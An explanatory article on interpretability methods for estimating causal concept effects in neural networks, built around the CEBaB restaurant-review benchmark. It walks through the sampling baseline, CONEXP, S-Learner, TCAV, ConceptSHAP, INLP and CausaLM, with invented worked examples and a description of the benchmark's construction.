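# Sampling-based baselines and specialised methods for estimating causal concept effects in neural networks

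## What the causal effect of a concept on a model is, and how it is measured

A causal concept effect is the change in a model's output caused by changing one human-level concept in its input. For example, the model might be a neural network that predicts a star rating from a restaurant review, and the concept might be the quality of service the review describes. Researchers estimate these effects to learn what a network's predictions depend on, such as whether a system that screens job applications responds to applicants' experience or to their gender. The network under study is called the explained model, and a method that estimates the effects is called an explainer.

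Most explainers are fairly complex. Some search the network's internal representation for a direction that stands for the concept, and others train a second model alongside the first. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, compares several of them with a very simple baseline. The baseline picks another real review with the desired concept values, runs the network on both reviews and subtracts one output from the other. It matched or beat most of the other methods. How concerning this result is depends on what the methods estimate and how the benchmark scores them.

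### One review and one causal graph

Abraham and colleagues give a toy restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A classifier takes the review as input and outputs a probability for each rating from one to five stars. We want to know how much the waiter's rudeness lowered the predicted rating.

A concept's causal effect is defined for a change between two values, such as service going from negative to positive, so we have to specify the alternative to the original value. In the toy example, the review could have described a friendly waiter or left the waiter out. The original gets four stars overall, and both alternatives get five.

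A concept, in this literature, is a property of an input that people recognise at a higher level than single words or pixels, and that takes a small set of values. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced the causal concept effect for image classifiers, where a concept might be the presence of a car. For the reviews there are four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), each with the values positive, negative and unknown, the last meaning that the text does not express an opinion. A small causal graph connects them to the model:

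$$U \longrightarrow (C_{\text{food}},\, C_{\text{service}},\, C_{\text{ambiance}},\, C_{\text{noise}}) \longrightarrow X \longleftarrow V, \qquad X \longrightarrow f(X)$$

Each arrow in the graph runs from a cause to what it influences. $U$ is the dining experience, $V$ is whatever else shapes the writing, $X$ is the text and $f(X)$ is the explained model's vector of class probabilities. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, suggest style, syntax and length as examples of what $V$ covers. $U$ and $V$ are background variables, which nothing in the graph causes and nobody records. Goyal and colleagues stress that the arrow from $X$ to $f(X)$ differs from the others. A researcher who has the network can run it on any text, whereas the process that turns a dining experience into a review is mostly unknown.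 Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in the part of the graph that produces the text.

An intervention sets a concept to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and the intervention $do(C = c')$ replaces the equation for $C$ with the constant $c'$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the restaurant example, "service = positive" replaces the equation that normally derives service from $U$, while the lobster, the decor and the writer's habits stay as they were. The altered system then produces the counterfactual text, which is what the same person would have written about the same evening had the waiter been friendly. "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" is a reasonable guess at it.

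A confounder influences both the concept under study and the text or outcome, so the two are correlated even if one does not cause the other. If good management gives a restaurant both attentive waiters and fresh lobster, reviews that praise the service will tend to praise the food too, even though the service did not affect the food. A mediator is a variable through which the concept exerts part of its effect. If slow service lets the lobster go cold, food quality mediates the effect of service. The graph above has no arrow from service to food, but more complex graphs do contain such paths. In the CV-screening graph from *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), gender influences the hiring label only through variables such as education and work experience.

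Confounders and mediators need opposite treatment. An estimate of the total effect keeps confounders at their original values but lets mediators change, since the change in a mediator is part of the concept's effect. Holding mediators fixed as well gives the direct effect. In the CV graph, gender has no direct effect on the hiring label, though it can have a sizeable total effect. Data alone cannot distinguish confounders from mediators, so researchers have to assume the direction of the causal arrows. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that both are correlated with the cause and the outcome, so a definition of confounding based on correlation would include both.

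### The missing text

The fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that Wang and colleagues trace to Holland in 1986, is that nobody can see both outcomes for the same patient, with and without a drug. The problem also arises for neural networks, even though anyone with access can rerun one as often as they like. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) explains that the network is deterministic and fully observed, but the counterfactual input is missing. For example, if a diner reviews a restaurant after an evening with a rude waiter, we don't have the review they would have written had the waiter been polite.

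The difference between the model's average output on reviews with good service and its average output on reviews with bad service measures a correlation rather than the causal effect of service. As an invented example, suppose that good service raises the model's prediction by one star, that good food raises it by two, and that the effects add up. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews with good service report good food, against 20% of those with bad service. The difference between the groups is then $1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.2$ stars, more than twice the effect of service. In general, the average output among texts that happen to have a concept value, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C = c]$, differs from the average output if every text were made to have it, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$.

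Goyal and colleagues built a case in which the true effect is known. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, an explainer that measures how the output responds to movement along a concept's direction inside the network, gave colour an importance score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the high score. *RATE* (2024) found a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Spurious associations substantially biased naive estimates of what those models reward.

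### Individual and average effects

The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) concerns one input. Let $x$ be a text that arose with concept value $c$ and background values $\varepsilon$, which here covers both $U$ and $V$. In the form that Toker and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x,\, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c',\, \mathcal{E} = \varepsilon)\right] - f(x).$$

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average over a population of inputs. Write $\mu(c) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$ for the model's average output when an intervention gives every text the value $c$. Then

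$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mu(c') - \mu(c).$$

Both effects are vectors with one entry per class, and the entries sum to zero because any probability one class gains must come from the others. The expectation in the ICaCE formula covers any randomness that remains once the background is fixed. If none remains, there is only one counterfactual text $\tilde{x}$, and the effect is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$. The original formula of Abraham and colleagues fixes the dining experience $U$ but not the writing variable $V$, so the counterfactual review may also differ in style.

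An average effect can be zero even when individual effects are large. Wang and colleagues borrow an example from the causal inference literature. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. Calling tails would have won you $10,000 on that flip, but over many flips the average effect of calling tails instead of heads is zero. Similarly, a concept can have a CaCE near zero while it pushes individual predictions strongly in opposite directions. Abraham and colleagues chose the individual effect as their main metric because they considered the practical question in explanation to be why a model gave a particular output for an actual input.

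The definitions depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails when concepts exclude each other. The new value must also specify a definite intervention. Epidemiologists face this problem when they study obesity, which Wang and colleagues cite as a classic ill-defined treatment. "Positive service" is somewhat vague in the same way, because the waiter could have been warm, quick, or knowledgeable about wine, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

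### The effect on the model and the effect in the world

The outcome in these formulas is the model's prediction, and a concept can affect that differently from the ratings people give. Across the edited reviews of Abraham and colleagues, changing service from negative to positive raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the prediction of BERT, an older language model that they had trained further on star ratings, by 1.42. For food, the effects were close, at 1.84 for human ratings and 1.90 for BERT. An explainer that reported 0.98 for service would be wrong about BERT, even though that number is correct for human ratings.

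The gap can be much wider when the model was never trained on the data. Toker and colleagues simulated interviews with nurses in which gender strongly affected the risk of workplace violence, with a true effect of 1.27, measured as the total change in class probabilities. The effect on Llama-3.1, a general-purpose language model that they used without further training, was only 0.23. Because of such gaps, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) discards the true labels before its analysis begins. If the dataset labels a mushy papaya "tasty" and the model predicts "not tasty", the method keeps the model's prediction so that the later steps describe the model's behaviour.

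### Scoring an explainer

For scoring purposes an explainer is an estimator. It receives a text $x$ and a concept change $c \to c'$, and returns a vector $E_f(x,\, c \to c')$ as its guess at the ICaCE. Its internal workings do not matter. To grade the guess, a benchmark needs something to stand in for the true counterfactual, and that stand-in is the reference counterfactual $\tilde{x}$. The ICaCE-Error is the average distance between the reference effects and the guesses over a set $D$ of text pairs:

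$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\, \tilde{x}) \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x),\; E_f(x,\, c \to c')\big)$$

A lower error is better. In the restaurant benchmark, people wrote the reference texts by editing real reviews. Toker and colleagues object that such edits are approximations, so an error of zero would mean perfect agreement with the edits, but not necessarily with the truth.

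Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Write $t$ for the reference effect, $e$ for the estimate and $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a vector.

- L2, $\|t - e\|$, responds to errors of direction and of size.
- Cosine distance, $1 - \frac{t \cdot e}{\|t\|\,\|e\|}$, responds to direction only. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.
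- NormDiff, $\big|\,\|t\| - \|e\|\,\big|$, responds to size only.

As an invented example, suppose the classifier has three classes: negative, neutral and positive. It outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) on the review with the rude waiter and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on the reference text with the friendly waiter. The reference effect is the second output minus the first, $t = (-0.2, -0.2, +0.4)$, and its length is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16} = 0.490$. Explainer A returns a vector with the right direction but half the length. Explainer B returns a vector with the right length, but it moves probability from the neutral class into the other two.

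| | Estimate | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Explainer B | (+0.2, −0.4, +0.2) | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0 |

For B, the difference $t - e$ is $(-0.4, +0.2, +0.2)$, with length 0.490. The dot product of $t$ and $e$ is $-0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.12$. Dividing it by the product of the lengths, 0.24, gives 0.5, so the cosine distance is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A is perfect and B mediocre by cosine distance, but B is perfect by NormDiff, even though it estimates that a friendly waiter makes a negative rating more likely. A also has the lower L2 error. B's L2 error of 0.490 is the same as the error, in this example, of an explainer that returned (0, 0, 0) for every input and so reported that service never matters.

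The three distances are tied together by an identity, which follows from expanding the square:

$$\mathrm{L2}^2 = \mathrm{NormDiff}^2 + 2\,\|t\|\,\|e\| \cdot \mathrm{Cosine}$$

When the effects are tiny, a wrong direction adds little to the L2 distance, but it increases the cosine distance as much as it would for a large effect. The largest possible effect, which moves all the probability from one class to another, has length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

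Abraham and colleagues let users choose the distance, depending on whether they care more about the direction of an effect or its size. Gat and colleagues add a separate criterion, order-faithfulness, which requires only that an explainer rank concept changes in the order of their true effects. Toker and colleagues report the plain mean of the three distances as a single error score. In the example, that mean is 0.16 for A and 0.33 for B, which doesn't show that B's NormDiff is perfect.

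## How the sampling baseline and the specialised explainers compute their estimates

Abraham and colleagues compared seven explainers on the restaurant reviews. Sampling, CONEXP and S-Learner need only the explained model's outputs, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM work on its internal representation of the text. None of the seven is trained on the pairs of original and edited reviews, which the benchmark uses only for scoring.

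Most of the specialised methods were designed for other purposes, such as removing gender bias from word vectors, so they had to be adapted for the benchmark. Some of the adapted methods return the same vector whether the service changes from bad to good or from good to bad.

### The sampling baseline

Abraham and colleagues call the baseline Approx, for approximate counterfactuals. It has four steps:

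1. A separate text classifier predicts the input's label (positive, negative or unknown) for each of the four concepts.
2. The label of the concept under study changes to the new value, and the other three labels stay as they are.
3. The baseline draws a random original review, one that nobody has edited, with this new combination of labels.
4. The explained model runs on both reviews, and the baseline subtracts its output on the input from its output on the draw.

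In symbols, if $x'$ is the review drawn in step 3,

$$\mathrm{Approx}_f(x,\, c \to c') = f(x') - f(x).$$

The toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," is labelled positive for food and ambiance, negative for service and unknown for noise. To estimate the effect of better service, the baseline samples a real review that is positive for food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise. Suppose it draws "Superb ravioli, gorgeous room, and our server could not have been kinder." In the previous section's invented example, a model with the classes negative, neutral and positive gave the toy review (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). If the same model gives the ravioli review (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the estimate is (−0.25, −0.35, +0.60). The reference effect was (−0.2, −0.2, +0.4), so this draw overestimates the effect.

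Another draw, "Nice pasta, pleasant patio, attentive staff", could have the opposite problem, because it has the same four labels but is much less enthusiastic. If the model gives it (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), the estimate is (−0.20, −0.05, +0.25). The label "positive" covers both "superb" and "nice", so the baseline cannot distinguish them. The estimate includes the effects of any other differences between the two reviews, such as the dish, the length or the writer's temperament, along with the effect of the service.

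However, two terms in the calculation are exact. The term $f(x)$ is the model's actual output on the review being explained, so the estimate is specific to that review. The term $f(x')$ is the model's actual output on a text that a diner wrote, so the network processes only the kind of input it normally handles.

The labels are less reliable. The concept classifiers that Abraham and colleagues trained reached macro-F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.90 on test reviews, depending on the architecture and training set. (Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight, and 1 is perfect.) As a rough guide, a classifier that got each label right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right for about 60% of reviews. For the rest, the baseline would match on at least one wrong label.

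The pool of candidates is also limited. Four concepts with three values each allow $3^4 = 81$ combinations, and the benchmark contains 2,299 original reviews, so an even spread would give about 28 reviews per combination. Real reviews aren't spread evenly, so an unusual combination, such as terrible food with praise for everything else, may have very few candidates.

### CONEXP

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is simpler still. It averages the model's output over all reviews with the new concept value and subtracts the average over all reviews with the old one:

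$$\mathrm{CONEXP}_f(c \to c') = \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|} \sum_{x \in D_{c'}} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} f(x),$$

where $D_c$ is the set of reviews with concept value $c$. Goyal and colleagues introduced it as a foil for their own method: it is the formula for the causal concept effect with the interventions taken out. They expected it to confuse correlation with causation, and it did. In one of their datasets of coloured bars, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, and the network ignored colour completely. The true effect of colour was 0.00, but CONEXP put it at 0.21. When they raised the imbalance to 99% against 1%, the network did start to use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, and CONEXP gave 1.00.

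For the restaurant example, suppose that the model's average outputs depend on food and service as follows:

| | Good food | Bad food |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | (0.10, 0.35, 0.55) | (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) |
| Bad service | (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) |

As in the earlier invented example, 80% of the reviews with good service report good food, against 20% of those with bad service. The average output is then (0.18, 0.35, 0.47) for good service and (0.71, 0.20, 0.09) for bad service. CONEXP subtracts the second average from the first, which gives (−0.53, +0.15, +0.38).

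Among reviews with good food, such as the toy review, better service lowers the probability of a negative rating by 0.25. CONEXP estimates a reduction of 0.53, more than twice as large, because most reviews with bad service also complain about the food. More data would not correct this, because averaging over thousands of reviews removes the random error that affects sampling but not the correlation between food and service.

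CONEXP also uses only the input's label for the concept under study, so every review that mentions a rude waiter gets the same estimate, whether the rest of the review is positive or negative.

### S-Learner

S-Learner comes from the study of treatment effects in medicine and the social sciences. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, wanted to know how effects vary between people, for instance how much a mailer raises turnout among different kinds of voters. The "S" stands for "single", because the method fits one model $\hat\mu(z, w)$ that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics $z$ and a treatment indicator $w$. The estimated effect for that person is the difference between two predictions:

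$$\hat\tau(z) = \hat\mu(z, 1) - \hat\mu(z, 0).$$

The idea predates its name, and *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces it to marketing research and to epidemiology, where it is called g-computation.

For the benchmark, Abraham and colleagues replaced the person's outcome with the explained model's output and the person's characteristics with the four concept labels. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's class probabilities from the labels alone. To estimate an effect, S-Learner runs this regression once with the input's labels and once with the target label changed, then takes the difference between the two predictions. Like the sampling baseline, it uses predicted labels for the input. They compare S-Learner to LIME, a widely used explainer that fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one but works with words or pixels instead of concepts.

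A logistic regression starts with a score for each class, multiplies it by a fixed factor for each label, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. If the toy review's labels give the three classes scores of 6, 9 and 5, the total is 20 and the probabilities are (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). Suppose changing service from negative to positive multiplies these scores by 1/3, 1 and 2.8. The scores become 2, 9 and 14, which total 25, so the probabilities become (0.08, 0.36, 0.56). The estimate is the new probabilities minus the old ones, (−0.22, −0.09, +0.31).

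The same factors can produce a different effect on another review. If bad food and ugly decor give scores of 15, 4 and 1, better service changes the probabilities from (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) to about (0.42, 0.34, 0.24). This adds 0.19 to the probability of a positive rating, compared with 0.31 for the toy review. S-Learner therefore adapts to the input more than CONEXP does, but only through the four labels, so two reviews with the same labels get the same estimate. It never uses the model's actual output on the input. For the toy review, it starts from the fitted (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), although the model's output was (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

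With the invented numbers, the estimates for the toy review compare with the reference effect of (−0.2, −0.2, +0.4) like this:

| | Estimate | L2 distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ravioli review | (−0.25, −0.35, +0.60) | 0.255 |
| Sampling, pasta review | (−0.20, −0.05, +0.25) | 0.212 |
| CONEXP | (−0.53, +0.15, +0.38) | 0.481 |
| S-Learner | (−0.22, −0.09, +0.31) | 0.144 |

With different numbers, the methods would rank differently, but each would err for the same reason. The sampling estimate includes the peculiarities of one other review, and the CONEXP estimate includes the effect of food. S-Learner avoids both problems but reduces every review to four labels.

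The accuracy of S-Learner's estimates depends on its assumptions. Künzel and colleagues require that the recorded characteristics include every confounder, which is doubtful for reviews. A cheerful diner may be more likely both to praise the waiter and to write warmly about everything else, and the four labels only partly capture that cheerfulness. The sampling baseline relies on the same four labels, so it has the same weakness.

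*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out another known problem, which is that the regression can overlook the treatment because it handles the treatment as one ordinary variable among many. The risk is probably small here because the regression has only four concepts to choose from, and most of them have sizeable effects on the predicted rating.

### TCAV

The remaining methods need access to the inside of the network. We can split the explained model into two parts, $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. The encoder $\phi$ turns the text into a long vector of numbers, the representation, and the head $h$ turns that vector into class probabilities. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, so that, for example, moving a vector along one direction makes the text it represents more "about service".

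TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, finds such a direction and measures how the output responds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it mainly for image classifiers. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, along with some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their representations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. The network's sensitivity to the concept on an input $x$, for class $k$, is the slope of the class's score $s_k$ (its value before conversion to a probability) in that direction:

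$$S_k(x) = \nabla s_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −1.0) and $v_C$ is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, so a small step towards the concept lowers the score for this class.

The original method reports the share of a class's inputs for which the slope is positive, rather than the slopes themselves. A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 80% of the zebra pictures. Because even a random set of pictures produces a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

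The TCAV score is the share of slopes that are positive, so it doesn't reflect how large they are. A concept that raises every zebra score by a negligible amount still gets the maximum of 1.0. This may have contributed to colour's misleading score in the experiment with the bars.

The benchmark requires a vector for each review, so Abraham and colleagues dropped the count and used the slopes themselves, one for each class. Kim and colleagues had mentioned using the size of the slopes as an option. The adapted version also applies the function tanh to each slope, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so the slope of −0.5 above becomes −0.46.

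The result is a poor match for the quantity the benchmark scores. A slope describes an infinitesimal step, but replacing a rude waiter with a friendly one is a large change, and the head's response may vary considerably along the way. The squeezed slopes also don't necessarily sum to zero across the classes, whereas true effects do.

The choice of training examples causes a more basic problem. For each concept, Abraham and colleagues trained the linear classifier to separate reviews that express a positive or negative opinion on it from reviews that don't mention it. The direction for service, for example, represents whether a review discusses the service, regardless of whether the opinion is good or bad. TCAV therefore returns the same vector for a change from negative to positive as for the opposite change. These two effects point in roughly opposite directions, so the vector can't be right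 for both.

### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had a different aim. They wanted to know whether a given set of concepts is enough to account for a model's predictions, and how much credit each concept deserves. They measure the first of these with a completeness score. Their procedure reduces the representation to its components along the concept directions and throws the rest away. A small neural network $g$ then tries to rebuild the full representation from those components, and the original head makes its prediction from the rebuilt version. If $a$ is the accuracy of these predictions, $a_f$ the accuracy of the intact model and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of a set of concepts $S$ is

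$$\eta(S) = \frac{a - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy, and a score of 0 means they are no better than guessing.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out the winnings of a team. It looks at how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins each possible subset of the other concepts and takes a weighted average:

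$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big],$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts. With two concepts, suppose that food alone gives a completeness of 0.6, service alone 0.3 and both together 0.8. Food adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it joins service, so its share is 0.55. Service adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.2 if it joins food, so its share is 0.25. The shares sum to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Yeh and colleagues chose Shapley values because no other way of dividing the score satisfies this property together with three others: equivalent concepts get equal shares, a concept that adds nothing gets zero, and shares add up when scores are combined.

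One concept can contribute more to a model's accuracy than another yet have a smaller effect on its output for a typical input. In the original paper, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews. Two were negative, one made up of direct attacks on the film, such as "wasting my time", and the other of milder criticism. They then appended typical phrases for each concept to the test reviews. The attacks lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder wording lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the larger share of the accuracy, with a ConceptSHAP value of 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps the model with weakly negative reviews, which the attacks would not identify.

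For the benchmark, Abraham and colleagues replaced the method's automatically discovered concepts with the four restaurant concepts, finding their directions in the same way as for TCAV. They also changed $\eta$ to return the class probabilities that the head computes for a particular review from the rebuilt representation, instead of an accuracy ratio, so that the output is a vector for each review, as the benchmark requires. The four concepts account for most of the models' behaviour, with completeness above 0.9 for every model tested.

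ConceptSHAP's vector measures how the prediction changes when information about a concept becomes available to the head. The formula doesn't include the new value $c'$, so ConceptSHAP, like TCAV, can't distinguish an improvement in service from a deterioration. Its sign convention is also awkward because the formula subtracts the output without the concept from the output with it. If the vector describes any change to the review, that change is therefore adding the concept, not removing it.

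### INLP

Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP, is a method of concept erasure: it removes the information about a concept from a representation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it for fairness, so that a system that screens job applications, for example, could not use an applicant's gender. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
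2. Remove the component of every representation that the classifier uses. For a concept with two values and a classifier with weight vector $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $\phi(x)$ with $\phi(x) - (w \cdot \phi(x))\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

The loop is necessary because a network usually spreads the information over many directions, so after one has been removed, a new classifier can often find another.

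Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, where a linear classifier could initially tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, the accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers expected this because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use. When INLP is used to estimate a concept's effect, a head with any non-linear layers might therefore still react to the concept.

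To turn erasure into an explainer, Abraham and colleagues subtract the output on the original representation from the output on the erased one:

$$\mathrm{INLP}_f(C;\, x) = h'(P\,\phi(x)) - h(\phi(x)).$$

Here $P$ is the combined projection from all the rounds and $h'$ is the head that classifies the erased representations. INLP ran for ten rounds on each concept, although the classifiers had already dropped to chance after four or five. The extra rounds may have done some harm. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

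INLP also doesn't protect against confounding. Suppose a representation has just two numbers, the first for food and the second for service, and a review is at (3, 1). Because good food and good service tend to occur together, a classifier trained to predict service will give some weight to food, say $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component along $w$ is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$, and subtracting $2.6\,w$ leaves (1.44, −1.08). The projection was meant to remove only service, but it also removed about half of the food value. Part of the change in the model's output will therefore be due to food, but the explainer will attribute all of it to service.

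### CausaLM

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) point out that INLP is prone to overestimating effects because it doesn't account for other concepts, and they designed their method with this problem in mind. Their running example is a sentiment classifier for political news. If a commentator uses harsher adjectives for some politicians than for others, erasing the adjectives may also erase information about which politician is being described.

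Instead of editing the representation, CausaLM trains a second language model whose representation lacks the concept. Training starts from the same pretrained model, BERT in their experiments, and continues on BERT's two original tasks, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Feder and colleagues add two more tasks, one for the treated concept, whose effect they want to know, and one for a control concept, which the model should keep:

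$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}.$$

Training lowers the total loss, so the minus sign pushes the encoder to make the treated concept hard to predict. At the same time, a small classifier on top of the encoder is trained to predict the concept from any remaining trace, and the encoder learns to remove that trace. The control term penalises the encoder if the control concept becomes hard to predict. For example, if service is the treated concept and food is the control, the encoder is penalised for removing information about service by discarding information about food.

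A new head $h'$ then learns the original task, such as predicting star ratings, from the new encoder $\phi'$. The estimate for one review is the difference between the two complete models:

$$\mathrm{CausaLM}_f(C;\, x) = h'(\phi'(x)) - h(\phi(x)).$$

Feder and colleagues originally measured only the size of an effect. They added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and averaged the total over all test texts. In their example, the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and the effect is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The benchmark version skips the averaging and keeps the signs, so the same change gives (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3).

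CausaLM requires a new language model for each concept, which makes it by far the most computationally demanding of the seven methods. In the benchmark, it controls for only one confounder, the concept most strongly correlated with the treated one, and leaves the other two restaurant concepts uncontrolled. Adversarial training is also hard to do well. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attribute seemed to have been removed, but newly trained classifiers of the same kind could often still recover it. Finally, the estimate compares two separately trained models, so differences unrelated to the concept, such as those caused by chance during training, count as part of the effect.

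### Removing a concept is not the same as changing it

INLP and CausaLM both estimate what happens when the information about a concept disappears. In the restaurant data, that corresponds to a change to "unknown", as when the toy review becomes "Excellent lobster and decor." Neither method can represent a change to "positive", even with better training, because both return the same vector whatever the new value is.

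This affects much of the benchmark, which has 9,768 pairs of reviews that differ in a single concept. In 3,841 of these pairs (39%), the concept is positive in one review and negative in the other. In the rest, its value is "unknown" in one review, and removing the concept matches the change only if that review is the end point. If it is the starting point, there is nothing to remove, so a perfect erasure method would report no effect.

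The average effects on BERT show roughly how large the mismatch is. Removing a complaint raised the predicted rating by 0.89 stars for service and 1.00 for food, while turning the complaint into praise raised it by 1.42 and 1.90. An explainer that estimated removal perfectly would therefore get the direction of a negative-to-positive change right, but would underestimate its effect by more than a third for service and almost half for food.

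### What each method needs

The table below largely follows the classification by Abraham and colleagues, who cite the methods' unequal access to labels and to the direction of change as one reason for the differences in scores. It departs from their classification on control for confounders, which they attribute to S-Learner but not to sampling. The sampling baseline draws a review that matches the input on the other three concepts, which holds those concepts fixed just as S-Learner's regression does. Both methods control only for the concepts that have labels.

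All seven methods also need a set of reviews already labelled with concepts to draw from, average over or train on. The column on labels covers only what a method needs to know about the new review it has to explain.

| | Access to the explained model | Labels needed for the new review | Uses the direction of change | Control for confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Approx) | Outputs only | All four concepts (predicted) | Yes | Other labelled concepts |
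| CONEXP | Outputs only | The concept under study | Yes | None |
| S-Learner | Outputs only | All four concepts (predicted) | Yes | Other labelled concepts |
| TCAV | Weights | None | No | None |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None | No | None |
| INLP | Weights | None | No, removal only | None |
| CausaLM | Training procedure, to build a second model | None | No, removal only | One concept, the most correlated |

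## Results on restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the edited reviews on which they scored the seven explainers.

### How crowdworkers built the benchmark

The collection began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. Workers earned $0.25 per text for rewriting a review to meet a set goal, such as turning praise for the food into a complaint or hiding the diner's opinion of the service, while trying to leave everything else as it was. Their edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts, with between five and six edited versions per original on average.

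Five workers then judged whether each text was positive or negative about each concept or did not mention it, and five rated the text from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five agree. By this rule, 99% of the edits met their goal and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. In 642 cases a worker judged their own edit, but removing those judgements changed the majority in only 24. Each pair used for scoring consists of an original and its edit, or two edits of the same original.

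Abraham and colleagues kept all versions of a review in the same part of the data, so no model was trained on one version and tested on another. If any version lacked a majority label, they moved all versions of that review to the training data. This left about 3,360 texts for development and testing, all with labels that most workers agreed on, so the scored reviews are less ambiguous than ordinary ones.

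The full training set has 11,728 texts, but the explained models learned from a smaller version with 1,755, one from each family of a review and its edited versions. A model trained on whole families could learn a concept's effect by comparing the texts within them, which few real datasets would allow.

There were four explained models: BERT, its close relative RoBERTa, the early text generator GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. All are small by current standards. Each learned three versions of the rating task:

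- In the binary task, one and two stars count as negative, four and five as positive, and three-star reviews drop out.
- The three-way task adds three stars as a neutral class.
- The five-way task treats each star rating as its own class.

On test reviews, the models reached macro-F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on the binary task, 0.75 to 0.83 on the three-way task and 0.60 to 0.70 on the five-way task. Abraham and colleagues trained every model five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

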